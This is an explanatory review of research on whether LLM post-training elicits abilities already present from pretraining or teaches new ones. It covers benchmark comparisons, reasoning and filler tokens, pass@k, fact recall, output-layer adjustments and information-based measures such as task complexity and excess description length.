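Nathan Lambert, whose textbook describes the standard stages of post-training, also argued in 2025 that the hypothesis is incomplete because good post-training takes much more than a few examples. He prefers to describe post-training as elicitation. This description keeps the claim that abilities come from pretraining but drops the claim that a few examples are enough. That makes it easier to defend but harder to test, since almost any gain in a skill can count as elicitation.

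### Exam scores after reasoning training

Reasoning training raises scores on multiple-choice exams. The Chinese company DeepSeek built the chat model DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on the same base model. The scores below come from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA's questions.

| Exam | DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | Change in points | Fall in wrong answers |
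|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.5% | 90.8% | +2.3 | 20% |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.9% | 84.0% | +8.1 | 34% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 71.5% | +12.4 | 30% |

The MMLU score again changed least, and DeepSeek attributes the improvement mainly to questions on science, technology and mathematics. This fits a division between exams that mostly test recall and exams that reward working out the answer, though the last column makes that division less sharp. DeepSeek-V3 had only 11.5% of MMLU left to gain, and reasoning training removed a fifth of those errors, so part of MMLU's stability comes from good models already scoring near the maximum.

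Both sets of scores come from written answers. Evaluators usually prompt and score base models differently from reasoning models, so comparing the two would mix the effects of training with those of the testing method.

One way around this is to keep the model fixed and switch its reasoning off. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) forced models to leave the reasoning part of their output empty. The models included GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and Olmo-3-7B-Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3. They were tested on the MATH competition problems and on two collections of factual questions without answer options, TriviaQA and Natural Questions (real Google searches).

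| Model | TriviaQA: off | on | Natural Questions: off | on | MATH: off | on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2% | 60.1% | 24.6% | 30.7% | 25.9% | 80.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4% | 55.1% | 23.1% | 28.0% | 71.6% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8% | 12.7% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 65.5% | 64.9% |

Reasoning more than tripled GPT-OSS-20B's score on MATH. Surprisingly, two of the models also gained about 14 points on TriviaQA, whose questions seem to need no reasoning. Olmo gained as much on TriviaQA as it did on MATH.

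The method probably distorts some of these differences. A model trained always to reason first may do unusually badly when it can't, which would exaggerate the benefit of reasoning. On MATH, the method may have understated the benefit for the two smaller models. They scored so well with their reasoning section empty that they were probably writing out their working in the visible answer.

### Step-by-step answers as computation

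The usual explanation for flat exam scores separates style, which affects how an answer looks, from substance, which determines whether it is right. Writing out the steps before answering involves both. It is a format that anyone can recognise without checking the answer and that a few examples can teach, but it also changes which answer the model reaches.

Writing out intermediate steps helps because a language model passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers of calculation to produce each token, so each further token gives it another pass. A model that must give the product of 47 and 86 immediately has only those layers to compute it. If it first writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, those results become part of its input, and it only has to add them.

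In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether the extra passes help even when the text contains nothing useful. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answer factual questions with its reasoning on, then replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length and had the model answer again. The questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult questions, and EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates.

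| What came before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reasoning off) | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler sentence | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

On single attempts, meaningless filler gave most of the benefit of real reasoning. Some of this benefit may come from merely switching the model into its reasoning mode, which its developers may have trained more heavily. To check this, the team also tested a single copy of the filler sentence. Longer filler consistently did better than the single copy, which suggests that the extra computation helps. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy rose until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

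The content of the reasoning also mattered, particularly when the model had many attempts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off. This helped more than filler of the same length. For example, the model failed to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but succeeded when given the list it had produced of the nine earlier kings. Incorrect facts did harm. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right in 71.1% of cases when every fact in the reasoning was correct and in 32.2% when at least one was false. Question difficulty explains much of this gap, but a smaller gap remained when the team compared attempts at the same question.

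A supporter of the hypothesis can accept all this and say that post-training teaches the model a format called reasoning. But if a format can raise accuracy on MATH from 26% to 81%, the claim that post-training teaches only format is compatible with almost any exam result. The hypothesis then predicts flat scores only when the format adds no useful computation, or when the test records the model's choice before the model has written anything.

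### One correct answer in k attempts

Whether reasoning training creates new abilities or elicits old ones has become a dispute about repeated attempts. Researchers let a model answer each question k times and count the question as solved if any attempt is right. They call the resulting score pass@k. If a model has a probability p of solving a question on one attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

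A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A trained model that solves it 60% of the time is virtually certain to. The large gap between the models at one attempt (k = 1) nearly disappears at 256 attempts (k = 256). The gap should close like this as k grows if training only makes existing solutions more likely, but it should remain if training creates solutions that the base model could not produce.

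Yue and colleagues (2025) popularised comparing reasoning models with their base models at different values of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. In Gekhman and colleagues' summary of work on maths and code, trained models usually do better than their base models at small k but not at large k. This favours elicitation, in which training mainly raises the probability of correct answers that the base model could already reach. Liu, Diao and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. If they are right, the earlier results may partly reflect training runs that stopped too soon.

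The chance of passing pass@k by lucky guessing rises with k. Random guessing on a four-option exam gives a pass@16 of 99%, so pass@k is useless for multiple choice. Even on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, random guessing would produce at least one correct answer in 256 attempts about 23% of the time, and base models that guess sensibly could do better. A correct final number is therefore poor evidence of a correct solution, and a base model's score at large k may overstate its ability.

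Failing to solve a problem in many attempts is also only weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. Gekhman and colleagues compared pass@k on factual questions with reasoning on and off in the same models, for up to 100 attempts. The gap didn't close with more attempts, and it often widened. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled the score at some values of k. Since the parameters were identical, the model must have contained whatever it needed for those answers, yet 100 attempts without reasoning often failed to produce them. So even if long training lets a model solve problems that its base version never solves in hundreds of attempts, the base version might still solve them with a better way of answering.

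Any answer to the dispute also depends on how many attempts it is reasonable to allow the model. A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write every proof, and elicitation would explain any rise in scores.

### Recall of facts the model already has

The gains on TriviaQA suggest that a model may store many facts it can't readily produce. A knowledge test score depends on both the facts a model stored during pretraining and how well it can retrieve them, so post-training could raise the score by improving retrieval. The hypothesis's explanation of flat scores treats the test as a measure of only the stored facts.

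Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to measure storage and retrieval separately. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. To test retrieval, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction (for example, where a band played its first show, and which band played its first show there).

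GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this standard. Without reasoning, they failed to recall a quarter to a third of all the facts. Reasoning reduced that to 11% or 12%. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of those they had apparently not stored. It helped most with facts from little-read pages.

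The definitions make the gap between storage and recall look larger than it otherwise might. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored if a model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all four right only 66% of the time. The original passage may also help a model guess. However, the benefit of reasoning doesn't depend on these different thresholds, because the same four questions measured recall with and without reasoning.

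*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to recall facts directly, whereas the previous comparisons switch reasoning on and off in finished models. The researchers applied reinforcement learning to three instruction-tuned models, using factual questions that the models had to answer without any written reasoning. The reward was one for a correct answer and zero for anything else. The researchers removed test questions about any fact in the training set, so the training could not simply supply the answers. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

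| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 → 69.9 | 30.2 → 46.4 | 23.5 → 31.4 | 5.4 → 4.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.9 → 65.9 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 3.6 → 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.4 → 59.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 | 17.0 → 22.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

Accuracy rose by 5 to 16 points on three of the four tests. Supervised fine-tuning on the same material was much less effective on Natural Questions, where Llama's score fell slightly, and DPO barely changed most scores. Scores did not improve on SimpleQA because the models almost never answered its questions correctly before training, so the reward had little to reinforce.

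To find out where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question from the original models. When the correct answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of those samples, training turned about half of the model's failures into correct first answers. When it had never appeared, training still corrected 6% to 13% of failures. The original model may still have been able to produce those answers, since an answer with a 1% probability has a 28% chance of not appearing in 128 attempts. With 256 attempts, the original models nearly matched the trained ones. The team concludes that training made unlikely correct answers the most likely ones, without adding facts.

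Part of the gain could come from guessing more often and from learning the test's conventions. A wrong answer and a refusal earn the same reward, so a model that used to decline when unsure would learn to guess. Natural Questions also contains loosely worded searches, and training on them could teach a model which interpretation the answer key uses. But the models also improved on other datasets, except SimpleQA, which suggests that they learnt more than the conventions of Natural Questions.

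Ma and Hewitt show how much format can contribute to such gains. They trained GPT-OSS-20B by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, with reasoning enabled, and scored it in two ways. The exact-match score required the response to be the reference answer and nothing else. The more lenient score used another model to extract the answer from the response before comparing it with the reference.

| Test | Exact match: before | after | Lenient score: before | after |
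|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% | 63.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% | 18.2% | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 4.1% |

Exact match on TriviaQA rose by 27 points, but the lenient score rose by only 10, so most of the apparent improvement came from the model learning to give short answers in the expected form. The remaining 10 points are a substantial gain in recall. The team could not see clearly better reasoning in the trained model's text, and the model often just reached the right answer sooner.

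These experiments support the claim that knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, since post-training worked best on facts the models had already learned. But they also weaken the inference that scores should therefore stay flat after post-training, because a model's score on a knowledge test can rise by more than ten points without the model learning any of the tested facts.

Multiple-choice exams may hide this kind of improvement. Calderon and colleagues found that nearly all their models had more trouble recalling a fact when the question reversed its original direction. When the same questions came with answer options, the difficulty disappeared, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions. Seeing the right answer among the options apparently makes the connection much easier to retrieve. If so, an exam like MMLU already gives the base model much of the help that better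 recall would provide, so training that improves recall would raise the score less. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions with and without options, before and after the training that Yang and colleagues used.

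## Formal measures of how superficial post-training is

The superficial alignment hypothesis doesn't define the terms needed to decide whether a gain from post-training counts as elicitation or as a new capability. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a forum post, called the wording "a bit vague". Two research teams have tried to replace the undefined terms with measurements. One measures how much of a chat model's improvement can be reproduced by a change to the last layer. The other measures how many bits of information it takes to adapt a base model to a task.

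### Changing only the output layer

To predict a token, a language model first turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h, which represents what it has computed about the text. The output layer then multiplies h by a table of parameters, W, to give every possible next token a score, and the scores determine the probabilities. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, count a gain from post-training as superficial if changing only W in the pretrained model can produce it.

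They began with a base model and its chat version, and added an adjustment, ΔW, to the base model's output layer, so that

token scores = (W + ΔW) × h.

They gave both models the same text and trained ΔW to bring the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the chat model's. They avoided fine-tuning on outside data because it might have taught the model things that the chat model's post-training had not. They trained on about 3,100 questions from the same four collections as the test questions.

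The table shows the results for Llama-2. A classifier produced the toxicity score, and a GPT model identified the harmful responses. TruthfulQA here uses written answers instead of multiple choice, and two fine-tuned Llama models judged whether each answer was both true and informative.

| Llama-2 model | GSM8K | Toxicity | Harmful responses | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 0.77 | 66% | 34% |
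| 7B with the URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 0.00 | 7% | 41% |
| 7B tuned on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 0.86 | 84% | 42% |
| 7B with a new output layer | 14.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 66% |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 0.85 | 80% | 23% |
| 13B with the URIAL prompt | 17.7% | 0.00 | 5% | 50% |
| 13B tuned on LIMA's examples | 11.4% | 0.91 | 82% | 51% |
| 13B with a new output layer | 22.6% | 0.00 | 0% | 55% |
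| 13B chat | 32.4% | 0.00 | 0% | 71% |

A new output layer removed toxic and harmful responses as completely as Meta's post-training had, but it raised scores on GSM8K and TruthfulQA by less. Chen and colleagues calculate that it recovered on average 58% of the chat models' gain on GSM8K and 78% on TruthfulQA (the table's figures give about 80%). The TruthfulQA test had only 100 questions, so the 7B model's two-point shortfall means little, but the 13B model's 16-point shortfall is more convincing.

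The maths gap was wider in other model families. The new output layer recovered about a quarter of the GSM8K gain for Mistral-7B and 38% for a 3B Qwen model, but about 74% of the TruthfulQA gain for both. By this measure, post-training is almost entirely superficial for safety, mostly superficial for truthful answers, and much less superficial for maths.

One published example asks for the total cost of three kinds of pastry. The base model added the prices per dozen and ignored how many dozen the customer bought. With the new output layer, it calculated the cost of each kind correctly but gave the total as $894 instead of $694. The chat model got the total right. Chen and colleagues think that such calculations require combining information from across the text, which an output layer can't do. One addition error is weak evidence, but their token comparisons also support this explanation.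 The new output layer removed nearly all the difference between the base and chat models in roughly the first ten tokens of a response, but much less of it in later tokens.

Even so, a change they count as superficial nearly quadrupled the 7B model's GSM8K score. Part of that gain probably comes from the scoring method, which takes the last number in a response as the answer. In the published examples, the base model kept writing after it had answered. One response ends with a hint about the number of sprints someone runs each week, so this method would have marked it wrong even if its earlier answer had been right.

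Some of the gain is probably real, though. Once the new output layer makes a response open with "To find the total cost", the model writes out its steps, and those steps become input to the unchanged layers. A change to the output layer can therefore affect what the rest of the model computes. This can't happen on a test that compares the probabilities of four letters, because the model writes nothing before the program records its choice.

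Chen and colleagues also report some multiple-choice scores. They fine-tuned the 7B chat model on data known to undo safety training, and the rate of responses judged harmful rose from 0% to 96%. Attaching a variant of their adjustment brought the rate down to 8%. MMLU accuracy varied by only one percentage point, from 46.5% at the start to 46.6% after the fine-tuning and 45.6% with the adjustment.

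The variant adjusts token scores directly and doesn't use h, so it works on other models that share the same vocabulary. An adjustment learnt from the 7B chat model raised GSM8K accuracy by 7.4 points when attached to the 7B base model and by 10.2 points when attached to the 13B one. Both models received the same adjustment, so the 13B model's extra 2.8 points must have come from something it could already do. This is good evidence that part of the improvement in maths is elicitation.

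### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues ask how much information an adaptation adds, wherever in the model it acts. A program that solves 90% of school maths problems from scratch would have to be very long, because it would need code to interpret English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. If the program can use a pretrained model, it may need only a few lines. The difference in length shows how much the pretrained model contributes to solving the problems.

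They define a task, T, as a distribution of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program, P, whose average score is at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }.

If the program can also read the model's parameters, θ, the complexity becomes

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ },

where P_θ is the program with access to the model. The model's own size doesn't count towards the length. Subtracting the second quantity from the first gives the information that the model contains about the task.

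A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, meaning that some program of at most b bits reaches performance δ. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model is (b, δ)-adaptable to many complex and useful tasks with a small b and a high δ. The team plots the best score found at each program length because it has set no thresholds for "small" and "high".

### Prompts, datasets and adapters as programs

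The definition makes the supporters' different kinds of evidence comparable, because a prompt, a small training set or a small parameter change can each be part of a program with a length in bits. The team counts the Python script and any file it needs, but not the standard software libraries.

For a prompt, the file holds the prompt's text, compressed using the model's own token probabilities so that more predictable text takes fewer bits. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is one bit for a probability of one half and about ten bits for a probability of one in a thousand.

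For a small training set, the file holds the compressed examples. The program unpacks them and trains the model on them one batch at a time, then uses the trained model to answer the test questions.

An adapter is a small set of additional parameters that modifies the model's behaviour. The program stores the finished adapter, usually at 16 bits per parameter. The work of finding the adapter doesn't count towards the program's length, so an adapter trained on all 395,000 of the team's maths examples adds only its own length.

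Prompts usually scored best among the shortest programs, small training sets among medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest. URIAL, which uses a prompt, and LIMA, which uses a small training set, therefore fall on different parts of the same curve of score against program length.

### How many bits the models needed

The team tested three open base models: SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. Without adaptation, they scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%.

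A script that runs the model with an empty prompt already takes 369 of those 545 bytes (2,952 bits). The other 176 bytes (about 1,400 bits) raise the score from below 30% to above 70%. School arithmetic and the English needed to follow the questions could not fit in 176 bytes, so nearly all of that ability must have come from the pretrained model. A program about 275 times as long as the 545-byte one scored only six points higher.

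Translation gave a similar result. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's English-to-French BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 34.4. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, the models reached their best scores only with much larger programs of slightly over ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

### Complexity before and after post-training

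Post-training greatly shortened the programs needed for a good score. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about five million bits to reach its best GSM8K score of 67.6%, and one of about 25 million bits to reach its best IFEval score of 68.5%. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits had little effect on the score for either test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it much easier to reach.

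The results for SmolLM3 fit this account less well. Post-training raised its best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8%. Reaching even 58.4% with the pretrained model took a program of about 50 billion bits, which is roughly 16 bits for each of its three billion parameters, or enough to replace the whole model. Fine-tuning every parameter on maths problems still left the base model 24 points behind the post-trained one. Better fine-tuning might have closed the gap, but the result doesn't look like a case where a short program was enough to access an ability that was already there.

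The team acknowledges that the post-training data of both model families included training material for GSM8K and IFEval. Training on this material would shorten the programs that the post-trained models needed for those tests. To check this, the team also compared the models on translation and on e-SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. e-SNLI is the closest of their tasks to a multiple-choice exam because it has a fixed set of answers. The team presents the translation and e-SNLI results only as curves, without scores or discussion.

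The comparison may also overstate the contribution of post-training. In most of their experiments, the team treats the end of a model's first training stage as the end of pretraining. If they did the same here, the difference between the two versions includes the effect of the later stages that prepare a model for post-training, which used 150 billion tokens for Olmo 3 7B and 3.2 trillion for SmolLM3.

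### The objection to the output-layer measure

Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue against looking for superficial changes in the output layer. When they trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B, the resulting program was neither short nor accurate on GSM8K. They also see no reason to restrict superficial knowledge to what a single layer can extract from h.

The objection is convincing if "superficial" means that post-training adds little information. In Llama-2-7B, the output layer has 32,000 × 4,096 parameters, or about 131 million, which would take over two billion bits to store at 16 bits each. A prompt of a few hundred words contains far less information, yet it changes the activations in every layer above the input without changing any parameters. The output-layer measure can therefore count a change as superficial when it adds a lot of information, and fail to count one that adds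 very little.

But program length can't show whether post-training changes what a model works out about a text or only the words it chooses, which is what Chen and colleagues wanted to know. An instruction to solve problems step by step takes very few bits and changes the model's calculations a great deal, while a long list of preferred spellings takes many more bits and changes only style. The 2023 hypothesis is that post-training teaches *formats*, which is a claim about the kind of change as well as its size. A claim about size alone is easier to test but leaves out part of what people disagree about.

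New facts can also take few bits to encode. Raghavendra and colleagues taught a model about 100 news events that happened after its pretraining data ended. If a sentence about each event took 200 bits, all 100 would fit into 20,000 bits, a small fraction of the image-sized program. The adaptation would still look superficial by its length, even though it gave the model knowledge that pretraining could not have supplied. A short program shows that the model already had most of what a task requires, but not that the program added no knowledge.

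### A few-shot prompt as a short program

Solved examples in the prompt can determine whether an evaluator finds a flat score or a large gain after post-training, and task complexity offers a way to measure how much they contribute. A few-shot prompt is itself a short program, so an evaluator who puts five solved questions before each test question has already adapted the base model, using perhaps a few thousand bits. Without those examples, the base model has almost no program to adapt it, and its scores are lowest. The examples matter less for a post-trained model, which needs little further adaptation.

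Suppose a post-trained Olmo 3 32B scored 80% on GSM8K (an invented figure) with or without solved examples. Post-training would seem to have added at least 50 points over the unadapted base model, which scored at most 29.6%, and about eight points over the base model with its 545-byte program. Both figures would be correct, but the larger one includes the gain that the program could have supplied.

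Nobody can yet make the same comparison for MMLU, because the study's main tasks are maths, translation and instruction following, and the curve for a multiple-choice exam could have a different shape. If a base model reached its best MMLU score with a few thousand bits, the usual five examples would be enough to make the score look flat after post-training. If it needed five million bits, as Olmo 3 7B did on GSM8K, five examples would leave plenty of room for post-training to raise the score. Drawing the MMLU curve for one model before and after post-training would show which case applies to that model.

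### How far to trust the lengths

All the reported lengths are upper bounds. No general method can find the shortest program for every task, so the team tried many programs and kept the best, but a shorter one may exist. The result for Olmo 3 32B is therefore more certain than the claim that the pretrained Olmo 3 7B *needs* five million bits, and the true effect of post-training on program length may be smaller than it appears.

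The team tried to find shorter programs by combining a small training set with a few parameters that control how strongly each training step counts, but this didn't improve on the existing curve. They can't tell whether their estimates were already close to the best possible or the method was poor. They also can't estimate how long a program would have to be without a pretrained model, so they can't calculate the total information a model contains about a task.

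Short programs may also work only for certain models. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 were enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in the 32B version of Qwen2.5-Instruct, while the 1.5B and 7B versions gained little or got worse. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, where many of the surprising successes of unusual training methods appeared only when the model was already well suited to the task, while standard training kept working on harder tasks. A model that can be adapted to GSM8K in 545 bytes may need far more for a task that its pretraining covered poorly.

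### Measuring what a model absorbs from training

Excess description length, or EDL, is a third measure, designed to help tell elicitation from teaching. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, calculate it from the model's predictions during training. Before the model trains on each example, they record how many bits it would take to encode the correct answer using the model's current probabilities. They add these up over all n examples, then subtract what the final model would need for the same number of new examples:

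EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*).

Here ℓ is the number of bits needed to encode answer yᵢ to question xᵢ before the model trains on it, and L_test is the average number of bits needed to encode an answer to a new question using the final model. If encoding 100 answers takes 300 bits during training and the final model averages one bit per new answer, the EDL is 200 bits. If the training answers are random, the model cannot learn anything that helps with new questions, and the expected EDL is zero however long it trains.

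Donoway and colleagues also recommend scoring only the tokens of the answer itself. If every answer must begin "The answer is", those words take many bits to encode at first and almost none a few examples later, so learning the format produces an early burst of EDL unrelated to solving the problem. Critics and defenders of the superficial alignment hypothesis could use this method to separate format learning from learning to solve the problem, which a plain accuracy score mixes together.

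*Bits That Count* (2026) applied EDL to language models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to reach much of the model's best performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) counted parameters instead and found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen ones could recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters would take 1,600 bits. Recovering 95% of the gain took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

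These results suggest that elicitation takes little information, but a low EDL doesn't prove that a gain came from elicitation. The measure depends on the training method, so a different learning rate can change it. It also averages over all the questions in a test, so rare knowledge is hard to detect. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule that saves one bit on 1% of questions improves the average by only 0.01 bits per question. Post-training that taught a model a few new facts in one of MMLU's 57 subjects would barely change its accuracy or its average number of bits per question on the whole exam.
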